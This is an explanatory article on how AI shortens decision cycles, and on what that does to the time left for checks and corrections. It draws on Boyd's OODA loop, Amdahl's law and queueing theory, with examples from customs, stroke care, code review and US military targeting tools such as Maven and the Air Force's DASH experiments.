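# Decision compression: how AI shortens the cycle from observation to correction, and what that does to strategic margins

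## What a decision cycle is and what it means to compress one

A decision cycle is the sequence of steps that a person or organisation repeats to act on a changing situation: observing it, analysing it, approving a response, carrying it out and adapting to the result. Decision compression is the shortening of that whole cycle, including review and correction. The phrase appears mainly in writing about artificial intelligence (AI) in war, but the same thing can happen in a trading firm, a hospital or a computer security team. Compression matters because an organisation that acts sooner may have more or less time left to catch its mistakes, depending on how fast events and rivals move.

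### One decision in five phases

Suppose a water company's sensor reports a sharp drop in pressure in one district at two in the morning. The duty engineer compares the reading with the flow in neighbouring pipes and concludes that a main has probably burst under a particular street. Closing two valves would stop the leak but also cut off three hundred homes, so the engineer rings the shift manager, who has the authority to approve it and does. A crew drives out and closes the valves. Over the next hour pressure recovers across the rest of the district, but a nursing home rings to say its taps are dry. The company reopens one valve and corrects its map, which had placed the home on a different pipe.

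| Phase | What goes in | What comes out | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observing | Readings, reports, images | A dated record of what is happening | Whoever runs the sensors and the reporting |
| Analysing | That record, plus background knowledge | An explanation and one or more possible responses | The engineer, analyst or staff officer |
| Approving | The possible responses and their risks | Permission, refusal or a request for more work | The person with authority to accept the consequences |
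| Executing | An instruction that carries permission | A change in the world | The crew or operator, or whoever set a machine to the task |
| Adapting | Evidence of what the action did | A correction now, and a changed rule or plan for next time | The person who answers for the outcome |

Real decisions don't always follow the table neatly. A doctor in an emergency may run through the first four phases alone in a few seconds. A trading program runs them with nobody present, because the firm approved its trades when it switched the program on. This is called pre-authorisation, which means approving in advance what a machine may do when set conditions are met. The approving phase still exists, but it happens earlier, when the approver knows less about the case.

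### Boyd's loop, and what it leaves folded together

The best-known decision cycle is the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), which the US Air Force colonel and fighter pilot John Boyd developed from the 1970s onward. *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making* (2025), a policy note from the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, ranks it among the most cited and most debated ideas in modern military thought. The popular version is that the side with the faster loop wins. *Agile, Antifragile, Artificial-Intelligence-Enabled, Command and Control* (2021) makes the same claim, but only if all else is equal between the opponents. All else is rarely equal, and Boyd's account of orientation explains why.

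For Boyd, orientation is the picture of the world that people bring to a situation, formed by inheritance, culture, past experience and current events. In *Organic Design for Command and Control*, a briefing whose last printed version dates from May 1987, he called it the *Schwerpunkt*, a German military term for the point of main effort, because it shapes how people observe, decide and act. Orientation therefore affects even the first observation, and each pass through the loop changes the orientation that people carry into the next. In the water company's case, the faulty map affected what the engineer looked for and which options seemed safe, so a faster engineer with the same map would have cut off the same nursing home.

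Chet Richards, who turned Boyd's pencil sketch of the loop into a computer graphic in 1995, found the phrase "OODA loop" by itself on only five of Boyd's 319 earlier slides, with no definition on any of them. In the finished diagram, which appears in Boyd's *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, arrows marked "implicit guidance and control" run directly from orientation to observation and to action, showing that a practised person can act without a separate moment of decision. Boyd also labelled decision a "hypothesis" and action a "test". In his 2020 paper *Boyd's OODA Loop*, Richards warned that readers lose much of the idea's value when they treat it as a simple sequence.

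In *Speed versus Quickness*, Boyd's colleague Chuck Spinney describes how the side with the faster loop can still be deceived. He imagines two adversaries, A and B, of whom B has the faster loop. Over several months, A builds a deception to persuade B that it will attack in a different place from the one it plans to, and monitors how far B believes it. When A strikes, B reacts at once, in the wrong direction. Spinney compares this to the Normandy landing of 1944. The Allies had spent months convincing the German command that the invasion would come at the Pas-de-Calais, and could check through broken codes that the deception was working. German units were quicker at the tactical level, but the high command still held back its armoured reserves long enough for the Allies to secure a beachhead.

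The five-phase cycle maps fairly easily onto Boyd's loop. Observing matches "observe", executing matches "act", and analysing covers the deliberate part of "orient", though people's existing beliefs affect all five phases. The other two phases, approving and adapting, need some justification.

A pilot alone in a cockpit chooses and permits a manoeuvre in one act, so the single word "decide" covers both. In an organisation, different people usually choose and approve, and AI affects the two steps differently. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) places the main contribution of military decision-support software in the observe and orient phases, where it sorts raw intelligence and assembles a coherent picture. RSIS (2025), a Singaporean school of international studies, lists AI under "orient" and also under "decide", where software predicts outcomes and recommends actions. A recommended action still needs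 approval, and an article in War on the Rocks (2026) describes a failure that depends on this difference. Rival interpretations drop out earlier in the process, the software presents a single best target, and the commander approves the only option on the screen instead of choosing among several. Under Boyd's four headings, the commander still "decides". Treating approval as a separate phase shows that the choice has moved into analysis and the commander only consents to it.

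White (2026), of the US Army War College, follows the same drift further. In White's account, fused sensor displays first merge observing and orienting into "recognition", and forecasting then turns recognition into anticipation. At the highest speeds, anticipation and decision merge into a prediction that triggers action once its confidence score passes a threshold the commander has set beforehand. White gives automatic air-defence guns as a system that already works this way. One reader objected beneath the article that a fused display is only better observation, and that merging the two steps may bypass orientation without speeding it up. That reading is more faithful to Boyd, and it strengthens White's warning, because an untested assumption would then pass through to the action. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), a proposal about military robots, places the conflict between AI's speed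 and human control inside the decision cycle, where it is sharpest in the approving phase.

Adapting needs its own phase because it takes time. Boyd drew feedback as arrows, which don't show how long it takes. Small Wars Journal reports that the Swedish researcher Berndt Brehmer argued that Boyd's model is really a set of stages with several loops among them. *Agile, Antifragile, Artificial-Intelligence-Enabled, Command and Control* describes the "Dynamic OODA Loop" that Brehmer built to include the delays Boyd left out. In *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 1*, Murray, Annett and Giordano (2026) use a version that adds "consequence" at the end, because a military action has immediate, intermediate and lasting effects, each of which feeds later decisions. Boyd came close to this idea in his 1987 briefing, which distinguishes directing what people do from assessing what they are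 doing and asks that the assessment not interfere with the work.

### Where the phrase comes from

The older expression is "compressing the kill chain". A kill chain is the military sequence from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. Jones and Kinsella (2026), in *Iran war shows how AI speeds up military 'kill chains'*, explain that the US military used the expression to mean shortening the time between identifying a target and using force against it. By that definition, the military did not set out to shorten the assessment after the strike, though assessment is nominally part of the chain. In 1987, Boyd wrote of a command system that would "compress time" differently. Trust and shared experience would let subordinates act without waiting for explicit instructions. Boyd offered this as an alternative to buying more sensors and computers.

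Later authors use "compress" for different things. Kallberg (2020), in *In an evaporating OODA loop, time is of the essence*, writes that faster cyberattacks compress the time defenders have to respond. In that case the attacker does the compressing, and the defender's own cycle may be no faster than before. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2025) warns that military AI outside nuclear weapon systems may "compress decision-making timelines" and so raise the risk of miscalculation in a crisis, which could mean a faster process, a shorter deadline or both. The Estonian think tank ICDS (2026) is concerned less with speed than with how compressing decision cycles affects judgment, accountability and trust.

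The term "decision compression" reached a wide audience during the US-Israeli air campaign against Iran. The Guardian used it on 3 March 2026 for the collapse in the time needed to plan strikes. On the same day, Fortune (2026) quoted Craig Jones, a political geographer who studies military targeting, as saying that AI was recommending targets faster, in some ways, than the speed of thought. Vision of Humanity, a website on peace and conflict, links the term to the same remark. War on the Rocks uses a related term, "command compression", for a problem that clearer rules of delegation would remedy. White uses "recognition compression" for the merging of the first two steps.

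None of these works sets out the five phases or requires review and correction to shorten along with the rest, so the five-phase sense is a working definition. It improves on the looser usage by separating two claims that the 2026 coverage tends to conflate: that planning a strike now takes seconds, and that the whole process of striking, learning what happened and correcting course has sped up to match.

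### Faster steps, more decisions, better decisions

Speeding up one step can leave the cycle almost as long as before. *Decision Age* (2026) models a command system that combines reports from several sensors, and calculates how old the information is by the time it is used in a decision. In the baseline case the average was 4.22 seconds. The researchers divided this among three causes by switching each on in every possible order and averaging the results, since any single order would skew the shares. The interval between sensor readings accounted for 45 per cent, the rule that reports must corroborate one another for 42 per cent, and the communication chain for 13 per cent. The researchers note that engineering effort and money nevertheless go to the communication chain.

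Decisions per hour measures throughput, which can rise without any single decision taking less time. Vision of Humanity reports a US military objective of 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. A thousand officers who each took an hour to make one decision would meet that target. Identifying compression also requires knowing how long a typical decision takes from first observation to known result.

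A faster decision is not necessarily a better one. *StreamDecisionBench* (2026) tests language models on streams of text that keep changing, where a model loses credit for wrong answers and for right answers that arrive late. The researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning in two models, Terra and Luna. Terra answered 0.77 seconds sooner at the median, kept an untimed accuracy of 81.9 per cent and raised its timed score to 55.5 per cent. Luna answered 1.13 seconds sooner, but its untimed accuracy fell by 46.4 points and its timed score fell to 30.9 per cent. In an interview with O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, the former US official Steven Feldstein made a similar point about war, saying that leaders had conflated speed and scale with military victory.

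### Window, delay and margin

The value of speed depends on the decision window, which is the time available before events or a rival's move make a choice pointless or irreversible. Some windows close abruptly. *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026) describes a simulated conveyor belt on which each part reaches a sorting gate 400 milliseconds after a camera records it, and passes through by default if no decision has arrived. When every answer arrived after that point, a good decision policy and a worse one performed exactly the same, because both let every part through. In scenes from the video game *Doom*, where a late decision leaves the previous action running, delay lowered the score gradually.

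The time to action runs from the first observation to the completed action. The strategic margin is the decision window minus the time to action, which is the time left to check, reverse or negotiate. Psychologists have long measured time pressure in a similar way. A survey in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2026) lists models that use either the ratio of time available to time required or the difference between them. In a study of 197 people, the best-fitting model combined the two by dividing the shortfall in time by the time required. This suggests caution in using a plain difference, since a spare hour is a much larger margin for a ten-minute task than for one that takes a month.

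The feedback delay is the time from an action to reliable knowledge of what the action did. It determines whether any of the margin is left for making corrections. Suppose the burst main would empty the local reservoir by six in the morning, and the crew closes the valves at half past three. The window is four hours and the time to action is an hour and a half, so the margin is two and a half hours. The pressure readings and the call from the nursing home take an hour to come in, which leaves ninety minutes to put things right. If they had taken three hours, the margin would have run out before anyone knew there was something to correct.

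If software now cut half an hour from the engineer's analysis, the margin would grow by half an hour, because the reservoir drains at the same rate however fast the company works. When an opponent sets the window, as in Kallberg's cyberattacks, working faster can still leave a smaller margin. Suppose a security team needs six hours to isolate an intruder who needs ten to reach the backup servers, which leaves a margin of four hours. If automation cuts the team's time to three hours and the intruder's to four, the margin falls to one hour, even though the team now responds in half the time.

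A shorter cycle can also lead an organisation to drop checks even though the window for acting has not changed. The organisation can use the time saved to get a second opinion, but only if somebody delays acting. If it acts as soon as it can, the spare time comes after the action, when it helps only if the action is reversible and the feedback arrives soon enough. Waiting is also risky, though. Murray and colleagues point out that a quick decision based on a single snapshot may no longer fit a situation that has since changed, while a slower process that keeps checking for changes may finish after the window has closed.

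## How faster phases change the whole cycle and the time left for correction

If the phases of a decision run one after another, the length of the cycle is the sum of their lengths, so speeding up one phase can save at most the time that phase used to take. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law, and it gives a first estimate of how far AI can shorten a decision cycle.

### Amdahl's law

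Amdahl (1967), a computer designer at IBM, argued against the view that the future of computing lay in linking many processors together. About 40 per cent of the instructions executed in production runs managed data, and that share had hardly changed in ten years. This work seemed to be sequential, with each step waiting for the one before it, so it could not be split among extra processors. Amdahl concluded that effort spent on parallel processing was wasted unless sequential processing sped up by nearly as much.

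The 1967 paper contains no equations. The formula that now carries Amdahl's name uses p for the share of the original time that an improvement affects, and s for the factor by which that part speeds up:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If the original time is 1, the untouched part still takes 1 − p and the improved part takes p/s instead of p. Dividing the old total by the new one gives the speed-up, which can't exceed 1/(1 − p) however large s becomes. Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, applies the formula to AI in chip design. A tool that makes a fifth of the work twenty times faster speeds up the whole by a factor of only 1.235, and an infinitely fast tool would raise that to 1.25. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the formula to people working with AI agents. It treats routine subtasks as the parallel work and the novel part of a task, which a person still has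 to think through, as the sequential part.

### A worked example

This example and its figures are invented. A customs office at a port decides which shipping containers to hold on suspicion of smuggling. It adapts as soon as a result arrives, so adapting adds no time. AI first makes observing and analysing ten times faster, and the office later shortens approval and execution as well.

| Phase | Original hours | After AI speeds up observing and analysing | After the office also cuts approval and execution |
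|---|---|---|---|
| Observing: staff collect shipping records and scans | 6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Analysing: staff pick out a suspect container | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Approving: a senior officer reads the file | 4 | 4 | 0.1 |
| Executing: a crew moves the container to a secure yard | 2 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Time to action | 22 | 7.6 | 1.9 |
| Feedback delay: a search and a laboratory test | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| Whole cycle | 48 | 33.6 | 27.9 |

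Observing and analysing originally take 16 of the 48 hours, so p, the share of the cycle being sped up, is one third. If both phases become 10 times faster (s = 10), the whole cycle speeds up by a factor of 1/(2/3 + 1/30), or 1.43, and falls from 48 hours to 33.6. If software did both phases instantly, the cycle would still take 32 hours.

The same software has a larger effect on the time to action, because 16 hours is nearly three quarters of 22. The time to action falls by a factor of 2.9, to 7.6 hours. A vendor could therefore truthfully describe the same product as ten times, nearly three times or 1.4 times faster, depending on how much of the cycle the figure covers.

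### Why pressure moves to the approver

The senior officer still takes four hours to read a file, but this now accounts for 53 per cent of the time to action, up from 18 per cent. Approval has become the bottleneck before the hold, and most of the remaining savings lie there. Halving approval time would save two hours, while eliminating the remaining observation and analysis time would save 1.6. A manager who wants faster holds will therefore ask the officer to read less, delegate more or pre-authorise whole classes of container.

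Something similar has happened in software development, where colleagues review code before it goes into use. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to double their output with AI. The volume of proposed code changes eventually reached 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. After the order, changes that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20 per cent longer to go from first human review to completion than comparable changes. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, so the shift may be weaker at other firms.

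*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites broader but cruder data, which the company Faros AI collected on more than 10,000 developers in 2025. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98 per cent more changes, while review time rose by 91 per cent. The paper connects this to Goldratt's theory of constraints, a management theory which holds that speeding up a step other than the bottleneck does not increase the output of the whole process. This conclusion is harsher than Amdahl's. Under Amdahl's law, any hour saved shortens the time one case takes, but Goldratt's theory concerns how many cases are finished in a week, and hours saved ahead of the bottleneck don't raise that number.

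Waiting for approval also slows cyber defence. Lohn (2025) points out in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* that defenders may need permission to stop a program, wipe a computer or change the threshold of a spam filter, while attackers often work in small groups with a lot of autonomy. Where approvals limit how fast defenders can act, faster technology helps attackers more. Organisations can delegate these decisions in advance, but Lohn warns that they may be unwilling to take the technical and legal risks of doing so.

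The bottleneck moves to whichever long phase AI has left alone, which isn't always approval. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, tested software that picks out suspicious X-rays for urgent reporting. The trial covered 93,326 X-rays at five National Health Service trusts in England, and the researchers switched prioritisation on or off at random from day to day. Prioritisation cut the median time to a report from 47 hours to 34.1. The median time to a CT scan, the next test, was 53 days either way. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 44 days with prioritisation and 46 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

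This is roughly what Amdahl's law predicts. The 13 hours saved are little more than 1 per cent of the 46 days, and even instant reports would have saved only about 4 per cent. These percentages are rough because the reporting times cover all the patients, while the diagnosis times cover only the 558 with cancer. Woznitza, who works at the London hospital trust UCLH, said in a trust press release (UCLH, 2026) that the bottleneck was "everything that happens next": telling the patient, the CT appointment, the clinic slot and the meeting of specialists.

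However, an earlier and smaller study by members of the same team found a far larger effect. Radiographers reported each X-ray immediately and sent patients with suspicious results for a CT scan the same day, and the median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32. Faster reporting alone can't account for a month, so the drop probably came from scanning patients while they were still in the building instead of making them wait for another appointment. Making one phase fast enough can remove the wait before the next, an effect that a formula leaves out if it holds the other phases constant.

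### How many actions come before the first result

Suppose the customs office gives in to the pressure on approval. The officer gets a one-page recommendation and approves it in six minutes. Instead of sending a crew, the office has the terminal lock the container electronically, which takes twelve minutes. The time to action falls to 1.9 hours. The search and the laboratory test still take 26 hours, so the whole cycle falls only to 27.9 hours. Compared with the original arrangement, the office acts 11.6 times sooner and learns the outcome 1.7 times sooner.

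If the office opens a new case as soon as each hold is in place, the number of further actions it can take before the first result arrives is the feedback delay divided by the time to action. This was originally 26/22, or 1.2. It rose to 3.4 once AI had sped up observing and analysing, and it is now 26/1.9, or about 14. By the time the laboratory reports on the first hold, the office has placed thirteen more and started a fourteenth. An office running five cases at once would have placed nearly seventy.

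If the software misreads a cargo code, the office can repeat the mistake in all those holds before anyone finds out. Under the original arrangement, the office would have repeated it only once. The office can at least release the containers one by one, but when each action changes the conditions for the next, late feedback can also make the whole process unstable.

In a case like the customs office, the feedback delay makes up 93 per cent of the cycle once the officer's reading time has gone, so how quickly the office can learn from its mistakes now depends on the laboratory. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a US national security publication, argues that AI can shrink observing and orienting to almost nothing, but that the cycle will run at human speed as long as a person makes the decision. This is right about the time to action, but not about the whole cycle in a case like this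 one.

### The margin when both sides speed up

Safety analysts for nuclear power stations calculate a quantity much like the strategic margin (the decision window minus the time to action). In Fire Engineering's *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents*, the window runs from the shutdown of the reactor to the outcome the operators are trying to avoid. The analyst compares this window with the operators' median response time and the time they need to carry out the action. The analyst also counts the delay before the operators receive any cue that something is wrong, since a window can start closing before anyone observes anything.

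For the customs office, the window from the first suspicious record until the smugglers' lorry collects the container is initially 48 hours. With a time to action of 22 hours, the margin is 26 hours, which is ample time for a three-hour check in which the port of origin confirms what it loaded.

Suppose the smugglers also use AI and arrange collection within four hours. The office has cut its time to action to 1.9 hours, which leaves a margin of 2.1 hours, too short for the three-hour check. The ratio of the window to the time to action has barely changed, from 2.2 to 2.1, so the ratio alone doesn't show that the office has lost the time it needs for the check.

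If the window W and the time to action T both shrink by a factor of k, the margin between them shrinks by the same factor, from W − T to (W − T)/k. Whether the smaller margin matters depends on whether the checks speed up too. If software also made the check with the port of origin twelve times faster, it would take fifteen minutes and fit as comfortably as before. If the check depends on somebody in another time zone arriving at work, it still takes three hours. The ratio of W to T is a fair guide when checks speed up along with the rest of the cycle, but the difference between them is the better guide when checks don't.

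The next table gives the margin in hours for each combination. A negative figure means that the lorry leaves before the office can act.

| Time to action | Margin with a 48-hour window | Margin with a 4-hour window |
|---|---|---|
| 22 hours | 26 | −18 |
| 7.6 hours | 40.4 | −3.6 |
| 1.9 hours | 46.1 | 2.1 |

The officer's original reading time alone would fill a four-hour window. An office that keeps that reading time loses every container, which is one reason rivals keep shortening their cycles. Cutting approval brings the margin back above zero, but still far below the 26 hours the office had before either side sped up.

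The office has cut its time to action by 20.1 hours, so its margin grows if the smugglers shorten the window by less than that and shrinks if they shorten it by more. The break-even window is 27.9 hours.

### When only one side speeds up

If the smugglers carry on as before, the same software raises the office's margin from 26 hours to 46.1. The office can use some of that time to make better decisions. If the officer again took the full four hours to read, the time to action would rise to 5.8 hours and the margin would still be 42.2 hours.

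The office also gains the chance to correct a mistake after acting. Under the original arrangement, the laboratory result and the lorry both arrived at hour 48, so if the office had held the wrong container, it found out as the right one was leaving. Now the result arrives after 27.9 hours, which leaves the office 20.1 hours to look for the right one. With a four-hour window, the result comes almost a day after the lorry has gone, so the only useful checks are those the office makes before acting.

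Medicine has real cases of this kind, because a disease doesn't speed up when a hospital does. When a clot blocks a large artery in the front part of the brain, doctors can remove it through a blood vessel. According to the review *Diagnostic Test Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence in Large Vessel Occlusion*, this is the standard treatment up to six hours after the stroke begins, and in some cases up to 24. *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* (Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues, 2023) reports a 243-patient trial of software that looks for such clots on brain scans and alerts the medical team by phone. Four Houston-area hospitals switched it on one after another, in a largely random order.

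The software took less than five minutes on average to process a scan. The time from arrival to the start of treatment fell by about 11 minutes, from a median of 100. The gain is modest, as one would expect when a team still has to come together and prepare the patient. Patients arrived a median of 132 minutes after someone had last seen them well. A patient who matched both medians would have started treatment with 128 minutes of a six-hour window left, and the software raises that margin to about 139. Doctors shouldn't use the extra minutes to deliberate, because the treatment works less well the later it starts.

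### Where the simple sum goes wrong

Phases often overlap. If the customs officer starts reading three hours before the analysts finish, the original time to action is 19 hours instead of 22. Work within a phase may also run in parallel. Suppose the ten-hour analysis consists of a ten-hour study of shipping records and a nine-hour legal check, both started at the same time. Making the study ten times faster saves only one hour, because the legal check still takes nine. Wang makes the same point about chip design, where the total time depends on the longest chain of dependent tasks and on whether the people needed for those tasks are free. Wang therefore proposes measuring the time until a responsible reviewer can accept a change, because the time until the software produces one is a poor guide to how long the rest of the chain takes.

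Amdahl's law also assumes that the amount of work stays the same. *The Novelty Bottleneck* contrasts it with Gustafson's law, under which people use extra capacity to do more in the same time. The customs office could still spend ten hours on analysis but examine ten times as many records. Its time to action and its margin would not change, though it might choose its containers better.

Queues are a more serious problem, because they can make a decision take longer even when one phase gets faster. In the worked example, AI lets the office finish a file every 1.6 hours, but the officer needs four hours to read each one. After 16 hours the office has produced ten files. The officer has approved three and is reading a fourth, and six are waiting. The officer approves the tenth file 27.2 hours after the office opened that case. Before AI, a case took 20 hours, because a new file arrived only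 every 16 hours and the officer was always free to read it.

In that example the work simply arrives faster than the officer can handle it. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, show that waits can grow even when the reviewer has time to spare. They use a standard result from queueing theory:

average wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × average time per task

Here ρ is the share of the reviewers' capacity in use, and c² measures how much the time per task varies around its average. The first factor rises steeply as ρ approaches 1. The second reflects that waits are longer when task times vary more, because everything behind a very long task has to wait for it.

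In one illustration, a task takes a person one hour on average, with little variation. With AI the average falls to 51 minutes. Most tasks need only a half-hour check, but errors slip through in 15 per cent of cases and come back as extra work, some of it very long. If one task arrives every two hours, the queueing formula gives an average wait of 33 minutes without AI and 42 with it, which cancels the nine minutes saved on the task itself. Above about three tasks every four hours, the wait is shorter with AI, because the manual team is close to its limit and any reduction in average work shortens the queue a great deal. These results depend on chosen numbers, but the model shows that an organisation would need to measure how busy its reviewers are and how long the worst cases take once rework is included. The same model implies that reviewers under pressure will rationally let more of the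 AI's output through unchecked.

Some phases have a minimum length that no software can remove. Lohn notes that signals can't travel faster than light, that some algorithms are already as fast as mathematics allows, and that a defender may have to wait to install a fix if users tolerate only one restart a day. Strategic decisions stay slow because the people with a stake in them often have conflicting, unstated preferences that somebody has to uncover.

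Factors other than rivals can also set the window. Biology sets it for stroke, and a law or an agreement can set it in other cases. If the port adopted a rule that no container may leave within 24 hours of the first suspicious record, planning faster would not help the smugglers during that day. The office could again give the officer four hours with each file and still have a margin of 18.2 hours.

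## Observing and analysing: how AI shortens the work before a choice

Most published figures on the time AI saves in observing and analysing come from military targeting. Armed forces have tried for decades to shorten the time between spotting something and choosing what to do about it, and AI is the latest of several technologies they have used.

### From months to minutes

According to Jones and Kinsella, turning aerial photographs into a finished target package, the file of images and intelligence reports on one target, could take weeks or months in the Second World War. That was often fast enough for a factory, which doesn't move. In the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq fired Scud missiles from mobile launchers that drove off after each shot. By the time American radar had found a launcher's position, it could be miles away. The decision window was shorter than the time to action, so the strategic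 margin was negative.

Armed drones reduced this problem because the crew watching a target didn't have to call in another aircraft to strike it. The Predator sent back video by satellite within seconds and carried its own missiles. In November 2002 the CIA used one to kill an al-Qaeda leader, Qaed Salim Sinan al-Harithi, in Yemen.

Drones then created a new bottleneck in analysis, because they recorded more video than anyone could watch. By 2010 the US Air Force was worried about "swimming in sensors and drowning in data". *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a 2022 estimate by the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, that a single analyst would need 85 years to review one day of its satellites' images.

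The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to this kind of work. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir became the main industry partner. The project's best-known product is the Maven Smart System, a platform that shows intelligence from many sources on one map. Users can go from a detected object to a strike order without switching programs.

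Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that AI-assisted targeting in an early army exercise cut the time needed for a decision from as long as five hours to one. In 2026 Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said AI was reducing processes from hours or days to seconds. These figures can't be compared directly. The wartime figure covers the making of a whole file, the exercise figure covers a decision, and Cooper, in the remarks Jones and Kinsella quote, didn't say which processes he meant.

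### The steps between a sensor and a choice

The work before a choice has roughly five steps, and AI takes over a different part of each.

| Step | What the software does | What people still supply |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting | Brings feeds in different formats into one system | A decision about what to watch |
| Detecting | Marks possible targets in images and video | Confirmation that the label is right |
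| Fusing | Puts all the sources on one map | A judgement of what the combined picture means |
| Ranking | Orders the available aircraft and weapons | Priorities, and any constraint missing from the data |
| Drafting options | Proposes courses of action | The commander's aims, and a check that the plan would work |

AI may save the most time in collecting data. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Project Maven's founding director, said that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time getting data together and 3 per cent analysing it. If that is right, Amdahl's law implies that instant collection would make their work about 33 times faster, even if the software did no analysis. Cukor was speaking loosely in an interview, but his point fits how analysts worked before Maven, when they consulted several disconnected systems and sometimes carried printouts from one terminal to another.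 By 2024, Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources. Officials say the system processes about 6 million pages of text a day (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

Computer-vision models search live drone or satellite video and draw a yellow box around each possible target. An analyst confirms or rejects the label. Software fuses the detections with radar data, intercepted signals and documents on one map, which also shows the positions of friendly forces and civilians. When a user selects a target, an algorithm ranks nearby aircraft and weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel.

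Large language models came later. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the US government's mapping intelligence agency, said these models help analysts interpret an adversary's intentions, draft courses of action and find patterns across thousands of detections. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that Central Command used the language model Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise targets in the Iran campaign.

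Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before language models and 5,000 a day with them, according to the journalist Katrina Manson, whose account GZERO Media (2026) summarises. An anonymous official quoted in Manson's book on Maven called this sort of gain a fivefold increase in targeting speed. But the daily figures measure throughput, not how long any one target took to prepare.

### Twenty people and two thousand

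The most repeated claim about Maven is that it lets 20 people do the work of 2,000. It comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one exercise. The corps developed its version of Maven through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Each series began with simulations and ended with live fire at practice targets, and developers revised the software in 90-day cycles.

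With roughly 20 people in its targeting cell, the corps matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war, which had the help of more than 2,000 staff. Jones and Kinsella describe this as AI reducing a team of 2,000 to 20, but the comparison is between two different teams, one in a wartime operation and the other in exercises held some twenty years later. Probasco, who was mainly interested in how the army got the software built, gives no times or error rates for the comparison, so it isn't clear what "performance" covered.

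AI also accounts for only part of the saving, because Maven improved access to data and replaced paperwork too. Without the software, the army staff who coordinate artillery and air strikes had no easy access to satellite images, and they requested and granted permission to fire by hand.

The 1,000 decisions an hour mentioned earlier is only a goal. Probasco writes that army leaders hope firing units will reach it, and that it counts decisions to dismiss a target as well as to choose one. If a cell of 20 had to make all of them, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. A later CSET study raises the possibility that similar software could let planners revisit the decades-old 72-hour timeline for planning daily air sorties.

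### The Air Force's timed experiments

The US Air Force has published timings of people and AI tools on the same kinds of planning task. The timings come from its Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), two-week events in which software teams build tools and military crews try them in a simulated battle. In May 2026 the Air Force ran a larger version, called MASH, that joined several tools.

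| Experiment | Task | People alone | AI, or people using it | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-2, July–August 2025 | Match a weapon to a target | 3 options in about 16 minutes | 10 options in about 8 seconds | Error rates similar to people's |
| DASH-3, September 2025 | Draft a course of action | About 19 minutes | Under 1 minute | 97% of the best tool's options viable, against 48% of people's |
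| MASH, May 2026 | Three planning steps in a row | One tasking in 50 to 60 minutes | Five or six taskings in that time | Analysis still under way when reported |

Seven teams took part in DASH-2, six from companies and one from the military. The developers first watched crews work without AI and then built tools to help them, according to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). The final demonstrations compared crews using the tools with crews working without them.

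Estimates of how much faster the AI was range from 16 to 400 times. The timings in the table, which come from Major General Robert Claude, imply that the software was 120 times faster at producing a set of options. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) compares the time per option and gives a figure of 400 times. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, gave a figure of 16 times in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). The two larger figures cover only the time to generate options, not the time a crew needs to read them.

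Two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. A person who spent ten seconds on each solution would need almost 17 hours to get through one company's output, so the crew depends on the software's ranking and looks at the top of the list.

Some of the options were also wrong in ways that are easy to miss. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gives the example of the software proposing a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. Claude blamed the two-week deadline, which left no time to build in checks. That may well be right, since Ohlund said fixing one algorithm would have raised one company's share of valid recommendations from about 70 per cent to more than 90.

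DASH-3 had the most striking result. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), the Air Force's own account, presents it as a gain in both speed and quality, but the comparison favours the machines because it sets the best of several tools against typical human performance. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that the organisers had deliberately given the crews unfamiliar problems and put them under stress (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, 2026). Most of the participants knew air operations, but the problems also involved ships, space and electronic warfare. They had to absorb about 20 pages of briefing, and they often forgot or misremembered what they had read.

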